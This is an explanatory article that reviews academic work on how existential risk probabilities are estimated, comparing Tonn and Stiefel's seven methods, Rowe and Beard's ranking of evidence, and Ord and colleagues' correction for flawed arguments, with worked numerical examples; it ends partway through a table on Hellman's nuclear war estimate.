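# Academic reviews of the evidence behind existential risk estimates

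## What an existential risk estimate claims and why its evidence is hard to judge

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published many estimates of how likely such an outcome is. Some cover a single cause, or hazard, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and others cover every cause at once. Campaigners and governments quote these figures, but far fewer papers examine how they were produced and how far the methods deserve trust. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel published a first review in 2013. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) later surveyed published estimates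 and the methods behind them.

The reviewers use "existential risk" loosely. Beard and colleagues apply it to extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with these. Other authors prefer "global catastrophic risk" for a worldwide disaster that may not cause extinction.

### The parts of an estimate

A complete estimate has four parts: an event, a severity, a period and a probability. Rowe and Beard give an example from the asteroid literature, a one in ten million chance each year of an extinction-level impact. The probability is very hard to interpret if the event, severity or period is missing.

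Suppose an analyst believes that in any given year there is a 0.5% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and spreads worldwide. She also believes that one in ten such outbreaks would kill more than a billion people, and that one in a hundred of those would kill everyone. She expects the yearly risk to stay constant.

| What counts as the event | Chance in one year | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
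| A worldwide outbreak | 0.5% | 39% |
| An outbreak with over a billion deaths | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| An outbreak that ends in extinction | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

All six figures express the same beliefs, yet the largest is nearly 80,000 times the smallest, and a journalist could report any of them as "the risk from engineered pandemics". Scholars also disagree about how severe a catastrophe must be to count, so vagueness is not always due to carelessness.

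The right-hand column comes from a standard conversion, which Anders Sandberg sets out on his blog, *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*. If disasters arrive at a yearly rate λ, and each has a probability p of being bad enough to count, the chance of getting through t years without one that bad is exp(−pλt). The conversion holds only if the hazard stays constant, but people can change the hazard, and an alarming estimate may prompt them to try. Beard and colleagues therefore read most estimates as resting on the unstated condition that people keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the author made the estimate.

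The probability can also be a range. One study that Rowe and Beard cite gives 90% confidence that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold difference. Rowe and Beard complain that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such ranges to a single prediction by picking the middle or one of the ends.

### Two notions of probability, and the role of the prior

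On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens. An analyst can calculate the annual rate of eruptions of a certain size, for example, by dividing the number of past eruptions by the years on record. The analyst still has to decide what to count. Rowe and Beard note that in work on accidents with dangerous pathogens, it matters whether analysts record infections per laboratory-year or per worker-year. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count.

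The subjective or Bayesian view treats a probability as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way of measuring one. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit of value if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition is hard to apply to the end of the world because a winner could not use the winnings, although the same entry reports that a man in the UK placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

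Almost all existential risk estimates are at least partly subjective in this sense, but they need not be arbitrary, and the line between the two kinds is less sharp than it looks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and the paper treats the difference between their evidence and an expert's rough judgement as one of degree.

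A Bayesian starts from a prior, the probability she gives a claim before looking at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that some technology is dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Both then learn something that is twice as probable if the technology is dangerous as if it is not. The first moves to about 18% and the second to about 0.2%, so the first estimate is still about ninety times the second. After twenty independent pieces of evidence of that strength, both estimates would be above 99.9%.

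Most sciences have enough evidence that a scientist's prior seldom matters much. Beard and colleagues conclude that priors carry disproportionate weight in existential risk research, where evidence is scarce, and that anything that helps produce better priors is worth having.

There is no agreed method for choosing a prior. An old suggestion, the principle of indifference, is to give equal probability to possibilities when one has no evidence to choose between them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If probability is spread evenly over side length, the chance that a cube's sides are under half a foot is 1/2, but if it is spread evenly over volume, the chance is 1/8. Likewise, the principle gives extinction a probability of 1/2 if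 the future is divided into extinction and survival, but 1/3 if collapse is added as a third possibility. A prior of zero doesn't solve the problem, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero.

### No outcomes to check against

Everyday forecasters can correct a bad prior or a bad method by comparing their predictions with results. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way because there is no series of results to compare them with. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic theories "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

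Humanity's survival is usually weak evidence about which extinction estimate was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, and in 2100 humanity is still here. The first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of about 1.24 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the single weak clue in the example above. Survival would be strong evidence only against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of extinction.

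The historical record is also hard to use as evidence, because any event that wiped out humanity, or prevented it from arising, would have left nobody to record it. Every observer will therefore find a record free of such events, whether they are rare or common. Philosophers call this the anthropic shadow. Rare disasters that leave survivors are hard to count too, because one with a true probability of 0.4% a year has about a 67% chance of not appearing in a century of data. Near misses can fill in some of the record, but somebody has to decide what counts as near. Rowe and Beard ask whether to count an aircraft that clears a building by one metre, and whether to count one that clears it by two.

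Rowe and Beard see no clear way to establish how forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years relates to their accuracy on long-range questions, and they are not sure that the relation is even positive. Testing forecasters on short-range questions may therefore not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### Method, implementation and number

Nobody can check whether an existential risk estimate is correct, so a reviewer has to examine how it was produced. It helps to distinguish the method, its implementation and the resulting number. The method is the general procedure, such as multiplying a short chain of probabilities or polling specialists. The implementation is how well a particular study carried out that procedure, including which data it used, whether it gave reasons and whether it reported its uncertainty.

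A dispute over influenza research shows why the difference matters. Some laboratories have altered flu viruses in ways that might make them more dangerous, and several scientists tried to estimate the chance that this work would cause a pandemic. Beard and colleagues report that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier, in which a pandemic requires a laboratory-acquired infection and then a failure of biosecurity. The two sides' results differed by a factor of more than ten million. They disagreed partly about inputs, since Fouchier argued that historical infection data did not reflect current safety standards.

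Any grade for the method applies equally to both papers, even though at most one of their two numbers can be close to the truth. A poor method can also produce an accurate estimate by luck. A reviewer's high rating of a technique is a reason to expect better work from people who use it carefully, but it is only indirect evidence about any particular estimate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

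*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argued that for very small risks, the quality of the evidence changes the estimate itself, so it is a mistake to treat it only as a separate note on how much to trust the number. The paper was published in a journal in 2010, before any of the three reviews.

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors cannot have included the chance that their whole argument contains a mistake they failed to notice. What they have estimated is the probability of the catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision-maker needs is then

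P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Say there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is still about one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

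To judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical analysis estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws in biomedicine is probably at least that high, though the hard sciences may do better.

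They also split soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model built from it, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but too narrow a model. They left out the contribution of lithium-7 and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

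Their main test case was particle physics, where critics had worried that colliders might create something that could destroy the Earth. For one such machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, an influential analysis put the risk from "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival under natural cosmic rays without allowing for the anthropic shadow. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected bound was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that experts miss flaws in important arguments, but not that those flaws tend to hide a large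 danger.

The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's figure only doubles, to two in a billion. The term is in effect a prior, the risk one would assign without this argument, so it has the same problems as any other prior.

Ord and colleagues also answer several other objections. They argue that an estimate near zero has hardly any room to fall, so extra uncertainty is not as likely to lower it as to raise it. They also argue that a case for safety can be strengthened even though no argument is perfect, because a second, independent argument covers some of the cases in which the first one fails. They credit the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano with doing this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, where a bound drawn from the survival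 of dense stars backs up the theoretical reasons for expecting no danger. In response to the objection that their own reasoning might be wrong, they calculate that even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The correction matters most where the claimed risk is smallest. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of black-hole disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable. If the claimed risk is 10%, the same two one-in-a-thousand figures give 9.99%, a negligible change.

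Some published existential risk estimates are 10% or higher, but the arguments for them are often far weaker than a physicist's, so the formula matters again. Suppose an author estimates the risk at 10% and a reader thinks the reasoning has an even chance of being sound. A reader who would otherwise have put the risk at 1% should now put it at 5.5%, and one who would otherwise have put it at 30% should now put it at 20%.

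## Tonn and Stiefel's 2013 evaluation of seven methods

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) noted that researchers and commissions had claimed the risk of human extinction was high. In their view, none had used a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods on nine criteria and recommended using them in combination. They did not review the published estimates individually.

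The complaint is easiest to defend for estimates of extinction from all causes. Some analysts had followed explicit procedures by 2013, but they were addressing narrower questions, such as the safety of particle colliders. In 2008, Martin Hellman estimated the chance of one route to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of successive events, but a nuclear war might not cause extinction.

Researchers were slow to take up the better methods. Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody in the field had made good use of three of the seven (the whole evidence Bayesian approach, evidential reasoning and scenario-based elicitation), and that nobody had applied a fourth, Bayesian networks, directly to existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, still lists three reasons why robust probabilities are hard to assign: some catastrophes are so rare that there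 is little evidence about them, some would be entirely new, and some would come from several risks interacting.

### The four traditional methods

Tonn and Stiefel called four of their methods traditional. One of these, simple elicitation, consists of asking somebody for a probability. They also called the result a holistic assessment, which the assessor reaches through "informed reflection and contemplation". The assessor decides what event and period the question covers, thinks about whatever seems relevant, and states a probability, with no rule for getting from the evidence to the answer. Rowe and Beard point out that the answer may be a guess or a reasoned estimate based on a lot of evidence.

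Rowe and Beard grant that this produces a clear figure that is easy to use. But experts may give very different answers, and if they agree, they may only share a bias. Training might help a little. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of it can teach most people to judge reliably how uncertain they are, but few people who have published subjective estimates report having had such training.

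The whole evidence Bayesian approach requires the assessor to make more of her reasoning explicit. She divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates how likely each is to occur and how likely it would be to cause extinction if it did. She then combines the results and revises them using Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives.

Suppose someone gives nuclear war a 10% chance of happening this century and a 1 in 500 chance of causing extinction if it does. That adds 0.02% to her estimate of the total extinction risk. She gives a severe pandemic a 20% chance of happening and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, which adds another 0.02%. She gives an accident with some new technology a 5% chance of happening and a 1 in 50 chance of causing extinction, which adds 0.1%. The total is 0.14%. If she later learns that the accident is only half as likely as she thought, she changes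 one number and the total falls to 0.09%. Somebody who disagrees with her can also see where the disagreement lies. Beard and colleagues regard the ease of updating as the main attraction of the approach.

However, threats are often not mutually exclusive. A war and a pandemic could happen in the same century, and each could make the other worse. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to involve a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to take adequate precautions. An assessor could list "war and pandemic together" as a separate threat, but with ten threats there would be 1,023 possible combinations to consider.

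Tonn and Stiefel worked out a possible estimate of existential risk to demonstrate this kind of reasoning. Beard and colleagues left it out of their survey of published estimates because they thought it was clearly an illustration and not a serious attempt to measure the risk.

### Evidential reasoning and imprecise probabilities

Evidential reasoning tries to avoid the prior that the whole evidence Bayesian approach requires. The assessor takes one piece of evidence at a time and gives one number for how far it supports survival and another for how far it supports extinction. These numbers measure only what that evidence contributes, so they need not add up to 1. In an example from Beard and colleagues, the evidence is that humans adapt well to environmental change. Based on this evidence, an assessor might assign a probability of 0.3 to humanity surviving the next 1,000 years and 0.1 to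 humanity not surviving.

The remaining 0.6 is uncommitted, meaning that the evidence doesn't assign it to either survival or extinction, the only two possible outcomes. If none of it belongs to extinction, the probability of extinction is 0.1, and if all of it does, the probability is 0.7. These are the lower and upper probabilities, and a probability with such a range is called imprecise.

The assessor then needs a combination function, which is a rule for merging the contributions of different pieces of evidence. The best known is Dempster's rule, which takes its name from the statistician Arthur Dempster. Suppose the assessor also considers evidence about new weapons, and decides that it gives 0.2 to survival and 0.3 to extinction and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of the adaptability evidence by every part of the weapons evidence:

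| | Weapons: survival 0.2 | Weapons: extinction 0.3 | Weapons: uncommitted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptability: survival 0.3** | 0.06, survival | 0.09, conflict | 0.15, survival |
| **Adaptability: extinction 0.1** | 0.02, conflict | 0.03, extinction | 0.05, extinction |
| **Adaptability: uncommitted 0.6** | 0.12, survival | 0.18, extinction | 0.30, uncommitted |

If one piece of evidence supports an outcome and the other is uncommitted, the product counts toward that outcome. If they support opposite outcomes, the product counts as conflict. The products total 0.33 for survival, 0.26 for extinction, 0.30 uncommitted and 0.11 for conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by the remaining 0.89 so that they add up to 1, which gives about 0.37 for survival, 0.29 for extinction and 0.34 uncommitted.

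The probability of extinction now lies between 0.29 and 0.63. This range is still wide, but it is narrower than the range from the evidence on adaptability alone (0.1 to 0.7) or weapons alone (0.3 to 0.8).

This method can avoid the problem with the principle of indifference. An assessor who knows nothing can leave all of her probability uncommitted, so she doesn't have to choose between 1/2 and 1/3 according to how many outcomes she happens to list. If she then uses Dempster's rule to combine her ignorance with a piece of evidence, she gets the same result as she would from the evidence alone. Other people can also challenge her reading of one piece of evidence without sharing her starting point.

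Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the assessor mistakenly enters the adaptability evidence twice, its support for survival rises from 0.30 to 0.48, although she has learned nothing new. Such double counting is a serious danger because many arguments in this field draw on the same few historical records.

The rule can also give bizarre results when the evidence conflicts sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with a medical example. In a version adapted to extinction, two analysts are both certain that humanity will die out but disagree about the cause. One assigns 0.99 to a pandemic, the other assigns 0.99 to nuclear war, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to an asteroid. The asteroid is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule discards everything else as conflict and makes the asteroid certain. Other combination functions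 treat conflict differently, but then the answer depends partly on which function the assessor picks.

A range is also less convenient than a single number for calculating expected costs and benefits, though it may better reflect what the assessor knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that subjective expert judgement may be the best available evidence about AI catastrophes, but argues that policymakers need not ask for it only as probabilities.

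### Bayesian networks

The last of the traditional methods, the Bayesian network, was designed for threats that affect one another. An analyst starts with the outcome she is worried about and works backwards through the conditions that could lead to it. She draws each condition as a variable, with arrows to show which variables influence which. Then she gives each variable a probability for every combination of values of the variables that influence it, and a computer calculates the probability of the outcome.

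A small invented network has three variables: war, pandemic and the collapse of civilisation. War has a 10% chance of happening this century. A pandemic has a 30% chance if there is a war and a 10% chance if there isn't. The chance of collapse depends on both.

| War | Pandemic | Chance of this combination | Chance of collapse in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3% | 30% | 0.90% |
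| Yes | No | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| No | No | 81% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

The total chance of collapse is about 1.5%. War and pandemic occur together in only 3% of cases, but those cases account for about 60% of the risk. Treating the pandemic as independent of the war, while keeping its overall probability at 12%, would give a total of about 1.1%. The network is also easy to update without redoing the analysis. If a war breaks out, the chance of collapse rises to 12.5%.

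Even this small network needs seven probabilities, and the diagram supplies none of them. If ten yes-or-no conditions influenced the chance of collapse, the analyst would need 1,024 numbers for that variable alone. The closest application that the 2018 and 2020 reviews found was a model of catastrophic flooding in China, whose builders took their priors from experts or from other models. Floods have happened many times, so there is much more evidence about them than about a collapse of civilisation.

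### Three newer methods

Tonn and Stiefel described their other three methods as innovative. One is influence modelling based on environmental scans, where the "environment" is the whole of human knowledge. The analyst begins with a simple causal model of extinction, whose components might include the food supply, the spread of disease and the ability to rebuild after a disaster. She then searches widely for "leads", Tonn and Stiefel's term for anything that might influence one of the components. For example, a report of falling insect numbers might be a lead for the food supply. According to Rowe and Beard, Tonn and Stiefel had already carried out a scan in 2012 of factors that threaten various species with extinction.

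Rowe and Beard explain that a simple influence diagram records whether one component affects another, whether the influence runs both ways, and which influences come from outside the system. Readers can use it to find feedback loops and see which parts of the system might fail together, but they cannot calculate a probability from it because it does not record how strong each influence is.

Rowe and Beard don't think the lack of a number is always a defect. A policymaker may mainly want to know how a particular policy area will be affected, and an overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than no number. But a government choosing between two expensive programmes will eventually want to know which risk is larger, which a diagram of causes can't show.

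The scenario method again uses simple elicitation, but gives the assessor something concrete to think about. She imagines one way humanity could go extinct, then judges how representative it is of all possible futures and of the futures in which humanity goes extinct. She repeats this with other scenarios until she thinks she has covered all the routes to extinction, or at least a large share of them, and then estimates what proportion of all futures end in extinction. For example, if her scenarios together make up 2% of all futures, and she thinks they cover half of the futures that end in extinction, her estimate would be 4%.

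Beard and colleagues like the focus on extinction itself, because assessors using other methods can get absorbed in the processes that might lead there. Here the assessor has to ask what it would take to kill everyone. They also describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim interviewed infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many of the experts disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties a disease would need to do it. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and he obtained useful answers that agreed reasonably well. This is some evidence that scenarios help people engage with extreme events, but nobody can tell whether the experts' answers became more accurate.

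They might become less accurate. People tend to find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable, and they tend to give a higher total when somebody breaks a possibility into specific cases. An assessor who spends a day imagining extinctions could easily overestimate the risk. It is also very hard for her to estimate how much she has covered, because she has to judge how many scenarios she has failed to think of. If she had covered only a tenth of the routes in the example above, the answer would be 20%.

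In possible-worlds modelling, a computer does much of this work. Rowe and Beard summarise the method as using a computer to aggregate the risks along different paths to extinction scenarios. An assessor could, for example, describe the future as a series of events and give each a probability that may depend on earlier ones. The computer would then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in extinction. Twenty yes-or-no events produce more than a million paths. No assessor could imagine that many futures, and a computer might find dangerous combinations that nobody had thought of.

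But the computer only uses the events and probabilities that people enter. If someone enters one in ten when the true figure is one in a hundred, a billion simulated futures will give a precise but wrong answer. The model will also miss any type of catastrophe that its builders left out, an omission like the one the designers of Castle Bravo made.

### The nine criteria

Tonn and Stiefel assessed the seven methods on the following criteria:

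1. how much effort the people who assess the probabilities have to make
2. how much effort it takes to implement the method and keep it up to date
3. how well the method can model human extinction itself
4. how well it can incorporate scientific estimates of contributory events
5. how transparent its inputs and outputs are
6. how acceptable it is to academics, which includes its intellectual soundness
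7. how credible and useful its outputs are to policymakers
8. how easily one can explain the process and the results to nonexperts
9. how accurate the method has been in other contexts

Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method and, as Rowe and Beard report, gave no overall ranking. Simple elicitation takes very little effort and is easy to explain, but it hides the reasoning. The whole evidence Bayesian approach makes the inputs visible with modest effort but handles interactions badly. Evidential reasoning represents ignorance explicitly, but a result such as "0.34 uncommitted" is hard to explain to policymakers. Bayesian networks and possible-worlds models can represent the causes of extinction in detail and incorporate scientific estimates at many points, but they require the most work. An environmental scan shows where a policy might help, but not how much. Scenarios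 are vivid and easy to describe, although Beard and colleagues note that some research communities disapprove of them.

An overall score would therefore depend on the weight given to each criterion. A small research group might care most about effort, while a government with a large budget might care most about transparency. Beard and colleagues later rated methods on four criteria of their own, and their ratings show a similar trade-off. They rated Bayesian networks high for handling uncertainty but low for accessibility, and individual judgement very low for handling uncertainty but high for accessibility.

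Accuracy in other contexts is the only one of the nine criteria that directly concerns whether a method gives correct answers. But a method may do well on floods or factory accidents because analysts can learn from their mistakes there, which they can't do with extinction. None of the criteria specifically covers whether a method measures and reports its own uncertainty. Tonn and Stiefel clearly cared about this, since one of their methods is built around it, but a reader who only added up the scores could miss that method's main advantage.

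Even the criterion about scientific estimates, which sounds like the most objective of the nine, leaves room for judgement. Rowe and Beard list two of the scientific figures in Tonn and Stiefel's paper. One is a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic, from a biology paper whose authors counted about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years and called the evidence anecdotal. The other is a 2 in 100,000 yearly chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption.

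The eruption figure comes from a 2008 article by Bethan Harris. Rowe and Beard report that Harris gave a 1% chance of such an eruption within the next 460 to 7,200 years. If the chance is constant from year to year, that range corresponds to a yearly probability between about 1 in 46,000 and 1 in 720,000. Tonn and Stiefel's figure of 2 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000, is close to the top of that range and about 14 times the bottom. Harris also gave a 75% chance of an eruption within a million years, which is also about 1 in 720,000 a year. The higher figure may still be defensible, but a reader who sees only "2 in 100,000" would not know that Harris's estimates also support a much lower one.

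The pandemic figure is limited in a different way, because it is only the probability of a pandemic. An extinction estimate also needs the probability that a pandemic kills everyone. Humanity survived all ten influenza pandemics in the count, but that is only weak evidence that the second probability is low. If each pandemic had a 10% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have a 35% chance of surviving ten in a row. Most of the difference between high and low extinction estimates will come from this second probability, which the pandemic count doesn't provide.

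### The proposal to combine the methods

Tonn and Stiefel recommended using all of the methods. Researchers would apply each one and give the results to a panel of experts, who would reflect on them before making their own holistic assessments. The methods would also support one another. For example, environmental scans and extinction scenarios would identify what could contribute to extinction, and a Bayesian network could then attach probabilities to those causes.

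Under this proposal, the panel would still use personal judgement to reach its final number, but it would have much more information than an expert who simply reflects. Different methods also have different blind spots. A scenario might reveal a route to extinction that a network's builders had overlooked, and the network might show that a frightening scenario needs five improbable things to happen at once. If several methods gave very different answers, the panel would know that something was wrong with at least one of them.

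The methods might also agree only because they share inputs. The same pandemic frequency could go into the Bayesian list of threats, the network and the possible-worlds model, and the same few experts could supply the missing numbers for all three. A panel that saw similar results might take them for independent confirmations, which is the same mistake as entering the adaptability evidence twice. The proposal would work better if each result came with a list of its inputs.

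Rowe and Beard also objected that the proposal neglects context. They thought extrapolating from historical frequencies was extremely useful for natural hazards whose frequency is fairly easy to determine, but might be worse than useless for hazards that humans create or that are highly uncertain. A panel that receives all the results together might apply a number outside the context where it makes sense. They recommended choosing a cluster of methods that have already worked in the relevant field and suit the purpose of the assessment.

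This objection seems right about the choice of methods, but it doesn't rule out using a panel. Competent experts could be told to give the historical record heavy weight for asteroids and hardly any for a new technology. Rowe and Beard concede that a panel might be well placed to resolve such issues, though they consider this far from certain.

In 2020, Beard and colleagues also objected that passing every result through one panel would homogenise quite diverse perspectives, losing insight and introducing bias. Suppose the different methods give answers between 0.01% and 10%, and the panel settles on 1%. People will quote the 1% and may never hear how widely the results varied. The panel could avoid much of this by publishing all of the original results next to its own and by reporting a range.

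Their other objection was practical. Small groups do most of the research in this field, and many of them could not run seven methods and then convene a panel. If that became the expected standard, some researchers might not attempt empirical work at all. This objection is harder to answer, since paying for seven methods leaves less money for doing any one of them well. Beard and colleagues preferred to let researchers choose the methods that best suited their circumstances. The disagreement is partly about who is meant to do the work, because a government might easily afford an evaluation that a few academics could not.

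### When a range is high enough to act on

Evidential reasoning yields a range, and Tonn and Stiefel (2014) considered how to act on it in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*. They asked what society should do if one or more of the methods indicated that extinction risk was above an acceptable threshold. They described patterns that the lower and upper probabilities of extinction might follow over 1,000 years, and presented a framework linking philosophical views about obligations to future generations with actions society might take.

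If the lower and upper probabilities are both below the threshold, the risk is acceptable. If both are above it, there is a case for action however the remaining uncertainty is resolved. If the threshold falls between them, the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the risk is acceptable, and people have to decide whether to act anyway or look for more evidence first.

Where the threshold lies is an ethical question. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived acceptable risks from three obligations, which he called fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All of these risks were 10⁻²⁰ or lower. The corrected bound on collider disasters was 10⁻¹² per year, a hundred million times as high as 10⁻²⁰.

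No method could show that the upper probability of extinction is below 10⁻²⁰, because the chance of an undetected mistake in the argument would be far greater, for the reasons Ord and colleagues gave. Under Tonn's standard, the upper probability will therefore always be too high. The lower probability can still fall below the threshold, but in evidential reasoning a lower probability of zero only means that no evidence so far supports extinction.

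## Rowe and Beard's 2018 ranking of evidence and what well-known estimates rest on

Rowe and Beard began their 2018 working paper, written at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, with the point that how accurate an estimate has to be depends on what people want it for. Someone comparing a risk with a threshold, for example, only needs to know which side of the threshold it falls on. They also sketched a ranking of the kinds of evidence that can support a probability, and added an appendix on how published estimates were made. Readers can use the appendix to trace some well-known figures to their origins, and several of these figures depend heavily on a number that somebody simply chose.

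### What people use estimates for

Rowe and Beard distinguish between estimates used for prediction, prioritisation and coordination. An estimate used for prediction has to be close to the true probability. For example, an insurer who sells cover against asteroid damage will charge ten times too much or too little if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. An estimate used for prioritisation can be rougher, because policymakers may only need to know which of two catastrophes is more probable.

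An estimate meant for coordination can be even rougher. People use it to agree provisionally, to fill a gap so they can work on other parts of the problem, or to get the attention of an audience that wants a number. If everyone accepts that a risk is at least one in a thousand, they may agree to work on it even if some of them think the true figure is one in five.

The claim about prioritisation is slightly overstated, because knowing which catastrophe is more probable doesn't alone settle where money should go. For example, a sum of money might cut the chance of a pandemic by a tenth or the chance of a war by a hundredth. It would do more good against pandemics if war were three times as probable as a pandemic, but more good against war if war were twenty times as probable.

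Rowe and Beard also distinguish between using an estimate "in context" and "out of context". In context, it directly helps someone decide how to spend resources on reducing a risk. Out of context, it serves another purpose, such as justifying further research or drawing attention to a neglected subject. An author who only wants to draw attention may reasonably publish a rough number, but someone else may later use it in a cost-benefit calculation. Rowe and Beard therefore recommend that authors state the purpose of their estimates.

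The purpose of an estimate can affect the number as well as the care taken over it. A forecaster who wants accuracy has every reason to publish the figure she believes, but a campaigner who wants agreement may do better with one her audience will accept.

### A ranking by arbitrariness

Medical researchers have written a great deal about how to rank evidence, but Rowe and Beard found very little on how to rank probabilities. They proposed ordering them by arbitrariness, which roughly means how far a number depends on choices that the assessor could just as well have made differently. From best to worst, the order is approximately:

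1. frequencies calculated from the record of past events
2. judgements that rest on substantial evidence and come with a clear account of how the assessors reached them
3. pooled opinions of several experts
4. the opinion of one expert
5. an intuitive guess

Rowe and Beard call their ranking a rough outline that needs more research. They also warn that pooling opinions doesn't always cancel out the extremes, because experts who discuss a question may all move towards the most extreme view in the group. For some hazards, only the lower levels of the ranking are available. For example, artificial intelligence has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to calculate. Anyone who wants a probability has to rely on judgement, but can still choose a careful procedure over a casual one.

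The top level of Rowe and Beard's ranking is less arbitrary, but it is the best evidence only if the past events it draws on resemble the future one. The frequency of natural influenza pandemics is known from historical records, despite some disputes about what to count, but it may be a worse guide to engineered viruses than a good virologist's opinion. Rowe and Beard accept this, since they trust extrapolation far more for natural hazards than for human-made ones.

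The ranking also has no obvious place for models, although Rowe and Beard grade modelling in a separate table of methods. A model usually combines numbers from several levels. An analyst might multiply a probability from historical records by one from a survey and another from her own intuition. If the intuitive number is a hundred times too high, the answer will be too, however good the records were. It therefore makes more sense to rank each input than to rank the model as a whole.

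### How Rowe and Beard compiled the appendix

Rowe and Beard started from Bruce Schneier's 2015 list of resources on existential risk, the bibliography of a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. They found more papers by following citations and talking to colleagues. For each source they recorded the probability and described the method behind it.

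The result has 32 entries under 11 headings, which range from nuclear war to "unknown consequences". Ten of the entries come from Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which is the only source under four headings: ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences.

This is a sensible way to find the figures that people in the field already quote, but it doesn't reliably show what share of all estimates use a given method, because a search that starts from the field's own reading lists will mostly find work the field reads. Many of the entries also aren't estimates of existential risk. They include NASA's estimate of a 1 in 63,000 chance that a particular asteroid would hit the Earth, and a 5% chance that global warming will stay below 2°C by 2100.

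### Hellman on nuclear war

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year that nuclear deterrence would fail and full-scale nuclear war would result. He considered only one route to war, a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and divided it into four steps.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
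| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 0.06 a year | Count: three such events in 50 years |
| It does start one | 1/3 | Count: one of the three did |
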